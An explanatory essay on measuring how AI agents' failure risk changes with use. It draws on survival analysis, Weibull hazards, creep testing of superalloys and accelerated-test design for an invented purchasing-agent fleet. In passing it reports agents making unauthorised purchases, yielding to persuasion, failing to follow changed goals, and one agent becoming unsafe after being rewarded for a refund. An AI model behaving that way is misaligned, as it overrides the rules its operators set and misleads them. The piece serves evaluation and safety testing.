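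A count of failures also needs a measure of exposure. Pan and colleagues studied self-driving cars that four companies tested on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They defined failure as a disengagement, meaning that the car left autonomous mode, whether or not anything dangerous happened. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593.

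In the same data, disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Waymo's rate also appeared to fall, by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than a simple model of random events allows, and after correcting for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from zero. These trends all run over calendar time, while the companies were changing their cars and software, so they cannot show whether a single car becomes riskier the longer it drives without attention, which is what a time limit depends on.

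Nobody yet has a comparable collection of field logs for agents, linking each failure to its exposure, software version, tools, memory and permissions. According to Pan and colleagues, existing registries of agent incidents help people find similar cases but cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because they do not record how much the agents were used. Until those logs exist, operators have to gather this evidence from their own agents.

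Suppose a company runs 200 copies of a purchasing agent with persistent memory, and each copy has to work for 60 sessions between resets. The company might state its claim as follows.

| Element | Invented purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Order supplies that staff request |
| Failure | An unauthorised purchase, meaning an order that breaks a purchasing rule in force at the time |
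| Exposure | Sessions since the last reset |
| Required life | 60 sessions |
| Operating envelope | One version of the model and harness, a fixed list of tools, ordinary staff requests and occasional misleading offers from suppliers |
| Evidence | Tests before release, then a check of every order against the rules |
| When the evidence expires | After any change to the model, harness, memory system, tools or rules |

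The company has to decide some cases in advance, such as whether a duplicate order counts as unauthorised. If the payment system blocks a forbidden order, the company should log the attempt separately from completed purchases, because it is still evidence of how the agent behaves.

The choice of exposure unit can create a false trend. Chen and colleagues point out that one session may contain several tasks, and one task may stretch over several sessions. If a copy places one order per session in its first weeks and three per session later, a constant risk per order will look like a threefold rise in risk per session. Resetting the copy would not lower the risk per session, because it would still have three orders to place. The company should therefore also log orders, tool calls and compactions, and check which of these the number of failures rises with.

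### Survival, hazard and the Weibull curve

Let T be the session in which a copy makes its first unauthorised purchase. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a copy gets through session t without one, and the hazard h(t) is the probability that it fails in session t after surviving all the earlier ones:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

h(t) = Pr(T = t, given T ≥ t)

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

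With a hazard of 0.05% in every session, survival to session 60 is 0.9995^60, or 97.0%, so about six of the 200 copies fail.

Many copies will not fail while the company is observing them. Some reach session 60, and others leave service early because their department closes or the company replaces the model. Statisticians call these observations censored, because the company knows only that T is later than the last session observed. Dropping them would overstate the agent's failure risk. Survival analysis keeps them and counts each session they completed as exposure without a failure.

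Engineers often describe the pattern of failures with the Weibull curve, which treats exposure as continuous:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)

The scale λ is the exposure that about 37% of copies survive, whatever the value of k. The shape k determines how the hazard changes with exposure. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it might if new copies make mistakes until they learn the company's habits. If k equals 1, the hazard is constant, so a copy's past use doesn't affect its risk of failure in the next session. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, which is called wear-out.

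The table applies three values of k to the purchasing agent, with λ set each time so that six of the 200 copies fail by session 60. The last column shows the expected failures if the company adds a reset after session 30 and the reset makes every copy as good as new.

| k | Failures in sessions 1–30 | Failures in sessions 31–60 | Failures over 60 sessions with the extra reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
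| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The same extra reset halves the number of failures when k is 2 but increases it by about 40% when k is 0.5. An operator who assumes wear-out without testing for it could therefore cause more failures by adding resets.

Six failures are far too few to estimate k. Even with a constant hazard, four or more of the six would fall in the second half about a third of the time. The company would need about 30 failures to have a 90% chance of telling k = 2 from a constant hazard at the conventional 5% false-alarm rate. At six failures per cycle, that would take five cycles of the whole fleet, or about 60,000 sessions. If the fleet has no failures, the company can put an upper bound on the risk but can't tell how it changes with time.

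### A median life says little about high reliability

The shape matters most when an operator needs nearly every run to succeed. Setting S(t) to 0.5 and then to 0.99 gives two exposures whose ratio does not depend on λ:

t99 / t50 = (ln(1/0.99) / ln 2)^(1/k) = 0.0145^(1/k)

Suppose half of all runs survive 27 hours. Then 99% of runs survive about 20 seconds if k is 0.5, 23 minutes if k is 1, and 3.3 hours if k is 2. The time that 99% of runs survive can therefore differ by a factor of more than 500 for the same median.

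The figure of 27 hours comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that publicly available models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. A time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time.

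The 27 hours are therefore hours of human work, not a permitted running time for an agent. An agent may finish such a task much sooner, and one that runs for 27 hours may do far more or far less than a person would. The horizon also measures success rather than safety. An agent can fail to finish a program without harming anyone, or finish it but delete somebody's files in the process.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value for a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This uncertainty is still small compared with the effect of not knowing k.

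### What success on long tasks reveals about the hazard

Time horizons are nonetheless the largest body of data that bears on k. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard for each minute of human task time. If a task has many steps and any of them can end the attempt, success should decline exponentially with task length. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life. The proposal also made the testable prediction that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

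Ord withdrew the proposal within a year. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts a new analysis of METR's data that fitted Weibull curves and found k below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but k had hardly changed. If k is 0.6, the 99% life in the 27-hour example is about 84 seconds.

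Ord adds that a log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves nearly agree around the median, but the log-logistic gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

The data behind the k of 0.6 come from many separate tasks that differ in length and difficulty, and such a mixture can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard doesn't fall within any single run. The estimate therefore doesn't establish that an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is safer in the second, which would be an argument against time limits.

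The invented purchasing agents can illustrate this with exaggerated numbers. Suppose 100 copies serve departments that constantly press them to bend the rules, and each has a 5% chance of failing in every session. The other 100 serve calmer departments, and each has a 0.1% chance. The average hazard in the first session is 2.55%. By session 60, nearly all the copies in the demanding departments have failed and left the sample, so the average hazard among the survivors is 0.34%. That is a drop of more than 80%, although no copy has become safer.

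*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that when tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted k is only a lower bound on the k within a task. A fitted k of 0.6 could come from tasks whose own k is 0.6 or any higher value, including values above 1, where the hazard rises with time. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard (k = 1), yet the fitted k was 0.53. The curves that persuaded Ord therefore cannot rule out wear-out.

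Running the same task more than once supplies some of the missing information. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao assumes that the runs of a task share its difficulty and are otherwise independent, and that difficulty is distributed in the same way among short and long tasks. The chance that both runs succeed is then

Pr(both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

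where S is the success curve for single runs. The reason is that two runs face twice the total hazard of one, and a single run reaches twice the hazard on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If k is 1, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If k is 2, they both succeed as often as one run of an 85-minute task.

METR ran many of its tasks several times, so Zhao could apply this to its data. None of the main analyses gave a confidence interval for k wholly below 1. In METR's older data, the interval was wholly above 1 for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer data, the same was true for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test this way. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, the interval was no longer wholly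 above 1 for any of the ten leading models in the newer data. These results are some evidence against a falling hazard and rather weak evidence for a rising one.

### Longer tasks can be harder from the start

Even repeated runs compare short tasks with different, longer ones. Interpreting the result as a change during a run requires assuming that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each answer depends on the one before and a program can check every step. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It attempted each version eight times.

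It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps. So some of the apparent wear-out in data on long tasks may be difficulty present from the first step, which a time limit would not remove.

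Zhao also examined how risk changed within the long runs, where this objection does not apply. If the second half of a run were no riskier than the first, the chance of surviving both halves would be at least the square of the chance of surviving the first. The share of fully correct runs was 49.5 percentage points below that level at 48 steps in the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, and 13.2 points below it at 96 steps for gpt-oss-20b. The hazard must therefore have risen within at least some runs, though not necessarily in most of them or at every step.

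Zhao also ran a test that resembles a reset. Qwen3-8B was given the last 24 steps as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, and its errors fell back to the level of an ordinary 24-step task. The new prompt had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The test also required knowing the correct value halfway through, whereas an operator who resets a purchasing agent cannot be sure that the orders and stock figures it inherits are right. Still, this is close to the kind of result that would support a limit, because the risk rises within a run and falls after a fresh start. However, the evidence comes from two open models doing arithmetic without tools.

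### Evidence from conversations and simulated work

Studies of conversations measure the hazard at each turn, so they do not need to compare tasks of different lengths. In *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), nine models first answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight follow-ups designed to make them abandon the answer, such as emotional appeals and claims of expertise. Failure was the first answer inconsistent with the correct one. In the held-out test sample, 88 of 140 conversations failed within eight rounds.

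An abrupt change from one user message to the next raised the hazard, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, where 1 would mean no effect. Greater total change over the whole conversation seemed to protect the models, which Li and colleagues interpret as adaptation. This second finding is hard to accept as it stands, because they also report that the quarter of conversations with the most total change had a median survival of only 4.2 rounds, far shorter than low-risk conversations. A conversation that survives longer also has more time to accumulate change, so the apparent protection could partly be a result of survival.

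Li and colleagues describe the risk as accelerating over the conversation. Their model comparison does not settle this, because Weibull and log-logistic models ranked the conversations by risk equally well, and a log-logistic hazard always falls eventually. Eight rounds of deliberate pressure are also a poor guide to 60 sessions of office work. The more useful result for an operator is that sudden changes in what the user writes act like a heavy load, which can arrive at any time. A warning system that Li and colleagues built on these changes raised an alert before 76% of the failures and in 19% of the conversations that never failed. A limit on the number of rounds would not use these signals.

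Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the common assumption that drift keeps growing. They had three open models play customers of a shop or an airline, and at each turn compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which also had the customer's original goal. The difference fluctuated around a steady level and did not keep growing. To estimate that level they fitted

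D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise

where D is the difference at a given turn. If b is negative, a large difference tends to shrink again, and D settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B the estimate was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal at two points in the conversation.

A metal specimen in a creep test keeps stretching until it breaks, but in these conversations the divergence stopped growing. If the chance of failure depends on the current divergence, the hazard should also level off, and a time limit set beyond that point would gain little. But the conversations lasted only about ten turns, and divergence from GPT-4.1 is not a failure. The fitted equation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because random measurement error tends to make b negative even when nothing pulls the model back. An unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower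 one.

Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Andon Labs, uses much longer runs, in which an agent manages a vending machine business over more than 20 million tokens. The best models of the time made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that derailed, for example after it misread a delivery schedule, and the agent seldom recovered. Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context filled up. This is evidence against a full context as a simple wear-out mechanism, but it does not show that the hazard was constant, and the models are now old.

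### Which findings would justify a time limit

None of these studies measures how the risk of a harmful action changes over dozens of sessions with persistent memory, so the company with the purchasing agents could not take a value of k from any of them. The strongest published evidence of wear-out in conduct is Chen's test of compaction, where violations rose over successive summaries. That result would justify limiting the number of compactions but would not by itself justify limiting sessions, because a session may involve several compactions or none, and reinserting the rules is an easier remedy. If failure means forgetting a fact, AgingBench supports a limit for some memory systems but provides little support for one in others.

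The company could test this more directly on its own fleet by resetting 100 randomly chosen copies after session 30, leaving the other 100 running, and counting unauthorised purchases in both groups up to session 60. Random selection spreads demanding departments and busy periods evenly across the groups, so the comparison does not depend on a Weibull curve or on assumptions about how the copies differ. Fewer failures in the reset group would justify a limit, at least for copies working under the same range of conditions.

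If both groups failed equally often, the company should make every session safer, for example with a lower spending limit or human approval for unusual orders. Regular inspection could still be worthwhile, because an unauthorised standing order keeps costing money until somebody notices it. If the reset copies failed more often, the company should supervise new copies closely and reset them less. If failures followed particular requests, regardless of the copy's age, it should restrict those requests.

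This trial would also produce too few failures. With k at 2 and the rates in the table, the company would expect about two failures among the copies left running and fewer than one among those it had reset. To be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, it would have to repeat the trial about ten times, which would take about 600 sessions from each place in the fleet.

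## Shorten the test without changing how the system fails

The company with the purchasing agents needs a quicker way to find out whether its agents degrade over time. Engineers shorten creep tests by making the metal hotter or loading it more heavily. The results help predict how long a blade will last in service only if the test specimen fails by the same mechanism as the blade.

### How a creep test works

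The technician starts with a small bar of the alloy, cut so that the load pulls along a known crystal direction. A furnace heats the bar, and thermocouples measure its temperature. Once the temperature is steady, the technician hangs a weight to pull on the bar, and a gauge called an extensometer measures how far the bar stretches. Each bar normally yields one creep curve, for one temperature and one stress.

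Researchers stop some tests before the specimen breaks to see what is happening inside it. In *Rafting During High Temperature Deformation in a Single Crystal Superalloy*, Fedelich, Epishin and colleagues loaded wedge-shaped specimens of the blade alloy CMSX-4. Stress varies along a wedge, so one specimen provided six stress levels. The researchers interrupted each test several times, removed the surface layer, examined the metal under an electron microscope and put the specimen back under load. Their longest tests lasted 75 hours under load at 1,100 °C and 7,500 hours at 850 °C.

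CMSX-4 gets much of its strength from tiny cube-shaped particles that obstruct dislocations. In new metal the cubes are about 0.57 micrometres wide, and the channels between them are about a tenth as wide. Under load at high temperature, neighbouring cubes merge into plates that lie across the direction of the pull, a change called rafting. Fedelich and colleagues described its progress, from 0 for separate cubes to 1 for continuous plates, with the formula

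progress = 1 − exp(−A × exp(−Q/RT) × (1 + stress/955 MPa)^9.83 × time)

A is 1.16 × 10^10 per second, Q is 405 kilojoules per mole, and R and T mean the same as in the creep law. According to the formula, rafting at 100 MPa reaches its halfway point after about 16 hours at 1,100 °C and about 1,200 hours at 950 °C.

The table compares how heat and stress affect rafting and creep. The creep figures use the constants from the shear tests on the same alloy, so they are only a rough guide outside those tests' conditions.

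| Change to the test | Rafting becomes faster by | Creep becomes faster by |
|---|---|---|
| From 950 °C to 1,100 °C | 78 times | 360 to 1,700 times |
| From 100 MPa to 200 MPa | 2.4 times | 45 to 830 times |

Raising the stress or the temperature doesn't speed up rafting and fracture equally. The mismatch is worse for stress, because a heavily loaded specimen could break before it has rafted, although a blade under a lighter load would have rafted long before it broke. Raising the temperature speeds up the two processes more evenly, but it can also make the alloy creep by a different mechanism.

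### Three creep regimes in one alloy

Basoalto, Vermeulen and colleagues describe how CMSX-4 behaves between 650 and 1,200 °C in *A New Hyperbolic Tangent Modelling Approach for the Creep Behaviour*, a 2008 paper from Rolls-Royce and the research company QinetiQ.

At 800 °C or below, only a high stress produces noticeable creep. The specimen barely stretches during an incubation period of tens to hundreds of hours, probably because new metal contains few dislocations and they take time to multiply. It then stretches in primary creep by 20% to 30% at 650 °C under more than 800 MPa, and by 4% to 8% at 750 °C under more than 650 MPa. Dislocations cutting through the strengthening particles seem to be an important cause of this stretching.

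Between 800 and 950 °C, the dislocations mostly stay in the channels between the particles. The specimen undergoes little primary creep, and its creep rate rises for most of its life.

At higher temperatures the particles form rafts that obstruct the dislocations, so the specimen creeps slowly and steadily for most of its life. Dislocations pile up against the rafts and eventually cut through them, and the creep rate then rises sharply until the specimen breaks. The paper puts the boundary of this regime at 950 °C in one place and at 1,000 °C in another.

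Rolls-Royce's earlier creep model, CT07, assumed that every creep curve has the same general shape, dominated by tertiary creep. It had worked for several other alloys. For CMSX-4, it worked between 850 and 1,000 °C but got both the curve shapes and the rupture times wrong below 800 °C and above 1,000 °C. Basoalto and colleagues added terms for the missing behaviour, including one that holds the strain near zero during incubation. But their formula for the incubation period, fitted to colder and hotter tests, predicted several hours of incubation at intermediate temperatures, where the specimens showed none, so they had to add a correction that removes the incubation period above 820 °C.

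A strain limit taken from an even hotter, shorter test would lead engineers to withdraw blades at the wrong time. *Creep of CMSX-4 superalloy single crystals* (1999), from a research centre that the University of Cambridge runs with Rolls-Royce, reports tests at 1,150 °C and 100 MPa. Rafting finished within the first 10 hours, and creep slowed for a considerable time as the metal stretched. Once the strain reached about 0.7% (±0.3 percentage points), it grew rapidly and the specimen failed within a few tens of hours. At 950 and 982 °C, specimens of the same alloy still had half their life left at a strain of about 1%.

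The two papers also disagree about why rafted specimens eventually fail. The 1999 paper attributes failure to cavities that form mainly around casting pores, whereas Basoalto and colleagues point to dislocations cutting through the rafts. Both agree, however, that rafted specimens creep differently from unrafted ones.

An engineer can look for a change of mechanism by comparing the shapes of the creep curves and examining the metal under a microscope. Both checks need a reference from a few long tests close to service conditions.

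### Kinds of acceleration for AI systems

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe several ways to accelerate a test of an AI system:

- **Use-rate acceleration** fits more use into each day. A self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day will usually reach a rare failure sooner than one that covers 20.
- **Input-data acceleration** makes the inputs harder, for example by showing pictures of identical twins to a face-recognition program.
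- **Environment acceleration** puts the system in conditions that its training data did not cover.

Pan and colleagues extend these ideas to agents. Their harsher conditions include content planted to trap the agent, corrupted memory, tool targets it has no permission to use, and deliberate faults such as crashes or false values.

An agent with persistent memory can age, because its later behaviour depends on what it has accumulated. Hong and colleagues doubt that anyone can accelerate the ageing of software, because software usually does not age. That was reasonable for the systems they had in mind in 2021, mainly self-driving cars and image classifiers.

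A busier test can make such an agent accumulate history faster, and it can also give the agent more chances to fail. Only faster accumulation helps to show wear-out. Suppose a purchasing agent has a 1% chance of accepting any misleading offer, whatever its age. Ten times as many offers will produce about ten times as many failures, but the increase is not evidence that old copies are worse than new ones.

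The evaluator must also relate the test to normal use, using what Hong and colleagues call the acceleration factor. If a fault that normally takes 60 sessions appears after 15 sessions of a denser test, the factor is 4. But the factor means little if the two faults have different causes. To compare causes, an evaluator can read the agent's logs and try repairs, much as an engineer would examine a blade's metal under a microscope. If putting a lost rule back into the context stops the failures in full-length runs but not in the accelerated ones, the causes differ, even if the failure rates match.

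Fremont and others ran this kind of check on self-driving cars by repeating simulated tests on a real track (cited by Hong and colleagues). On the track, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. The simulation was useful for finding dangerous situations, but it also raised many false alarms and missed some real dangers.

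### Pre-filled context

The fastest way to imitate a long run is to give a new agent a long record and let it continue. The evaluator can then test, for example, the fiftieth session without running the earlier ones, and can start many copies from the same point. This speeds up failures that depend on what is in the context, such as a rule that becomes hard to find or a habit the agent copies from earlier replies.

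The main danger is giving the agent a record that it would not have produced itself. In tests by Menon and colleagues, inheriting GPT-4o mini's record made several newer models drift, although these models showed almost no drift in their own runs. The researchers also tried inherited records in a simulated emergency room, where an agent ranks waiting patients, and found that the effect depended heavily on the setting.

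Using the model's own record solves only part of the problem. In another of their tests, each model ran the simulated investment fund for profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the original system message to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and the reasoning version of Claude also did well. Nothing in the record was wrong when the models wrote it, but it became misleading because the instructions above it had changed. An evaluator could accidentally create the same conflict, for instance by filling the context with last month's logs after the company has revised its rules.

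An evaluator might also save time by giving the agent all its work in a single prompt. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared this shortcut with ordinary step-by-step runs on the same tasks. Nine models kept account balances, followed a changing variable or edited a string over 2 to 32 steps. In ordinary runs, the odds of success fell by about 36% each time the number of steps doubled. With a single prompt, the odds started lower but fell at nearly the same rate, about 33% per doubling. In a third version, which kept the separate steps but shortened the context, they fell by about 50% per doubling.

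The single prompt would therefore have given a fair estimate of how quickly success declines, but understated the success rate itself. The shortened context would have exaggerated the decline. These results come from mostly small or old models on artificial tasks, and similar rates of decline do not prove that the errors had the same cause. But the design is worth copying because it runs identical tasks in short and full form.

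To test an agent in long use, the evaluator should first let a few copies build their own full-length records. The evaluator can then give new copies either one of these records or an artificial one of the same length, followed by the same requests. If the copies given the artificial record behave differently from those given a real one, the artificial record is unsuitable for the main test.

### Synthetic memory histories

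An evaluator can generate months of conversations and pass them through the agent's memory system instead of filling the context. This makes the agent lose details and accumulate similar or outdated facts faster. The evaluator can also change one source of difficulty at a time, as Zhu and colleagues did in AgingBench's longer histories.

Packing too many changes into a test can create a failure that few users would ever meet. In one AgingBench history, the user moves to a new coworking space 40 times in 200 sessions. Naive RAG, which searches the original text, began to fail once a fact had more versions than a single search returned. That is a real weakness, but someone who moves twice in as many sessions would probably never trigger it. The evaluator should start with the number of changes found in real logs, then raise it in steps and see where the kind of error changes.

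Generated histories also leave out the effects of the agent's own mistakes. During AgingBench's test questions, the agent reads its memory without changing it, so a wrong answer never becomes part of the history. In real use, a purchasing agent that orders from the wrong supplier may record that supplier as the usual one and order from it again. Shao and colleagues studied a customer-service agent that became unsafe in this way after its own refund received a high rating. A history written in advance can include such a loop only if the evaluator already knows to write it in.

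Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet compared their mechanisms with several weeks of records from deployed agents. A company could do this on a small scale by saving the memories of some agents that have served a full term and comparing them with synthetic memories of the same age. It should compare the numbers of outdated and duplicate entries, and the agents' errors on identical requests.

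### Compressed calendars

Some agents spend most of their time waiting, for example for a price to fall or a delivery to arrive. A simulator can skip the waiting. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays several weeks of real news, market prices and social media posts on a simulated clock that moves forward only when the agent waits. The agent sees only what was public at each moment. All the data date from after 1 March 2026, later than the known training data of the models tested, so the models could not repeat outcomes from their training. A company that replays its own old records should take the same precaution.

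This saves calendar time without making any single day busier, so it distorts the test less than most other shortcuts. But the clock stops while the model produces its response, so an agent that takes ten minutes to answer can meet a five-minute deadline. The replayed world also doesn't react to what the agent does, whereas a real supplier might raise its price after a large order or write back with a question.

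The test should also wake the agent the same way the real service does. Jin and colleagues compared agents that chose how long to sleep, agents that wrote small programs to watch for events, and agents that managed a list of scheduled jobs. On tasks that required a web browser, agents that chose their own sleeping time sometimes skipped whole days. An evaluator who woke the agent every morning would never see this failure. The test should record what the agent did as well as how many days passed.

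Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up were the largest source of variation in the scores, ahead of the choice of model or waking method. Some runs went wrong persistently because the agent kept sleeping too long, forgot its instruction or spent its budget too early. Comparing one compressed run with one real-time run would therefore prove almost nothing, so the evaluator needs several of each, with the same tasks and dates.

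### More temptations and conflicting instructions

If an agent meets a misleading offer only once in 20 sessions, most test sessions give it no opportunity to fail in the way the evaluator is looking for. Putting an offer in every session provides 20 times as many opportunities, but it also changes the agent's history. The models in the investment tests seemed to copy their own past behaviour. Similarly, the agent may learn from its own refusals and become safer than it would be in service. If it accepts one offer, it may treat this as a precedent and accept the next. A long series of temptations may also look like a test to the agent.

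A stronger conflict may test a different ability. In addition to slow tests of drift, Menon and colleagues ran a blunt test, giving models a system message requesting profit and then a user message requesting low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system message in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had drifted in several of the slow tests. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted slow drift better than Qwen, but they usually obeyed the user in the blunt test. An evaluator who used the blunt test as a quick substitute for the slow ones would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

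It is safer to let the agent age with a normal number of temptations and test it separately. At chosen points, the evaluator saves the agent's context and memory, starts copies from them, and gives each copy a single temptation. The evaluator then deletes the copies to keep the extra temptations out of the original agent's history. Full-length runs with temptations at their natural rate can show whether the agent gives in to about the same share of them as the copies did at the same age.

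### An accelerated test for the purchasing agent

The company wants to know whether a purchasing agent is more likely to make an unauthorised purchase late in its 60 sessions than early on. Suppose that, according to the company's logs, a copy of the agent normally places one order per session and goes through three rule changes, three misleading offers and 20 compactions over 60 sessions. The company could test three groups of copies.

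| Group | Copies | Sessions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 60 | 15 simulated sessions, each with the work of four normal ones | Measure the effect of age |
| Normal | 20 | 60 simulated sessions at the normal density | Check whether the denser sessions change the failures |
| Live | 10 | 60 sessions with real staff, with a person approving every order | Find out what the simulation leaves out |

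In the dense group, rule changes, offers and compactions all become four times as frequent per session, so their proportions stay the same. But if the agent updates its persistent memory at the end of each session, it does so only 15 times instead of 60, which could hide some of the damage that repeated rewriting causes. The normal group is included to reveal such effects.

The engineers save the state of each copy in the dense group after the equivalent of 15 normal sessions and again after the equivalent of 60. They start 20 temporary copies from each saved state, and each temporary copy handles one ordinary request that comes with one misleading offer. This gives 1,200 trials at each age.

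Suppose the agents follow the wear-out example with k = 2, in which six of 200 copies fail by session 60, and misleading offers cause all the failures. A copy would then accept about 0.5% of the offers at session 15 and 2% at session 60. With 1,200 trials at each age, the company would have about a 90% chance of detecting this difference. Ageing the dense group takes the equivalent of 3,600 normal sessions and the trials add 2,400, which together is about a tenth of the 60,000 needed for ordinary observation. But the calculation treats the trials as independent, and 20 temporary copies with the same memory will tend to make the same mistakes, so the company may need more than 60 original copies.

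The trials have to be real purchasing tasks, even though it would be easier to ask each copy for its spending limit and check the answer. In AgingBench, agents did worse on tasks that depended on a fact than on direct questions about it, even though the model could complete the tasks when given the right evidence. Memory systems that rely on search often failed because the task did not name the fact, so the model had to work out what to search for. Systems that keep the whole memory in the context often still held the fact, but the model overlooked it during the task. Zhu and colleagues therefore regard scores on direct questions as a rough upper limit on reliability in use. A purchasing agent might state its spending limit correctly and still exceed it when a supplier offers a discount on a larger order.

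The normal group then goes through the same trials at the same two ages. Its 20 copies provide 400 trials at session 60, and at a 2% failure rate the company would expect 8 failures. Chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 3 to 14, so this comparison will detect only a large difference between the rates.

The causes of the failures are more informative. When a temporary copy accepts a misleading offer, the engineers can return to its saved state and repeat the trial several times, first with the current rules inserted word for word and then with the persistent memory cleared. If inserting the rules prevents most failures in the dense group, but only clearing the memory prevents them in the normal group, the two groups are failing for different reasons. The engineers should also compare when the failures occur. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) shows one way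 to do this. It uses survival curves and hazard models to separate early failures from late ones, and relates their timing to the reasons for them.

The live group is too small to measure a rare failure, but it may reveal conditions that the simulation lacks, such as staff who answer the agent's questions late or contradict one another. The engineers can add these conditions to the simulation and repeat the tests.

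If the dense and normal groups fail for different reasons, the company should not use the dense results to set a running time. It could repeat the test with two normal sessions' work in each session instead of four, much as an engineer would lower the furnace temperature after finding rafts that would not have formed in service.

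## Extrapolate from short tests to long service

When a specimen breaks after 300 hours in a creep test at 1,000 °C, engineers still have to estimate how long the alloy would last in service at 900 °C. They use formulas based partly on physics and partly on curve fitting, and they can check the results against decades of long tests. AI evaluators have no comparable formulas or long-term test data, so they should extrapolate much less.

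### The Larson-Miller parameter

The best-known formula follows from the creep law, in which the creep rate is A × stress^n × exp(−Q/RT). Suppose a specimen breaks once it has stretched by a fixed fraction B at that rate. Its rupture time t is then B divided by the rate:

t = (B / (A × stress^n)) × exp(Q/RT)

Taking logarithms to base 10 and rearranging gives

T × (C + log10 t) = Q / (2.303 × R), where C = log10(A × stress^n / B)

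At a given stress, the right-hand side is the same at every temperature, so the left-hand side must be too. The left-hand side is the Larson-Miller parameter:

P = T × (C + log10 t)

T is in kelvin and t in hours. The engineer breaks specimens at several stresses and temperatures, calculates P for each, and plots stress against P. If the method works, the results from all temperatures fall on a single line, called the master curve. The engineer then reads P at the service stress from the curve and solves for t at the service temperature.

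The derivation assumes that the same process controls creep at both temperatures, which is false if the creep mechanism changes between them. It also assumes that the material spends nearly all its life in secondary creep, when the creep rate is constant. *Larson-Miller parameters*, a teaching page from the French engineering school École des mines d'Albi-Carmaux, calls this second assumption "patently false", because tertiary creep can take up much of the life. The page still recommends the method for qualitative use with safety margins, because the results from all test temperatures in its worked example lie close to one master curve.

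There is also a problem with C. In the derivation C contains the stress, but the Larson-Miller method uses one value of C at all stresses. Stress can then affect the life only by changing P, which amounts to assuming that stress changes the activation energy Q. If Q is in fact constant, the quantity that depends on stress alone is

log10 t − Q / (2.303 × R × T)

This is the Orr-Sherby-Dorn parameter, an alternative to the Larson-Miller parameter. The same creep law can therefore lead to two different extrapolations, depending on which term the engineer assumes depends on stress.

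### A worked case

Take the specimen that broke after 300 hours at 1,000 °C, or 1,273 K. Many engineers set C to 20 when they have too little data to fit it. P is then 1,273 × (20 + 2.477), or about 28,600. At 900 °C (1,173 K) and the same stress, C + log10 t must equal 28,600/1,173, or 24.39. So log10 t is 4.39, and the predicted life is about 24,700 hours. Other values of C give very different answers from the same test:

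| C | Predicted life at 900 °C |
|---|---|
| 15 | 9,300 hours |
| 20 | 24,700 hours |
| 30 | 176,000 hours |

All three values reproduce the 300-hour test result exactly, but a second test at another temperature can help the engineer choose among them.

Choosing C amounts to choosing an activation energy, Q. With C at 20, Q in the example is 548 kilojoules per mole, close to the lowest value from the shear tests on CMSX-4. The highest value from those tests, 690, would raise the prediction to about 78,000 hours.

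The prediction also depends on the service temperature. If the blade actually runs at 915 °C, the prediction with C at 20 drops from 24,700 to about 12,200 hours.

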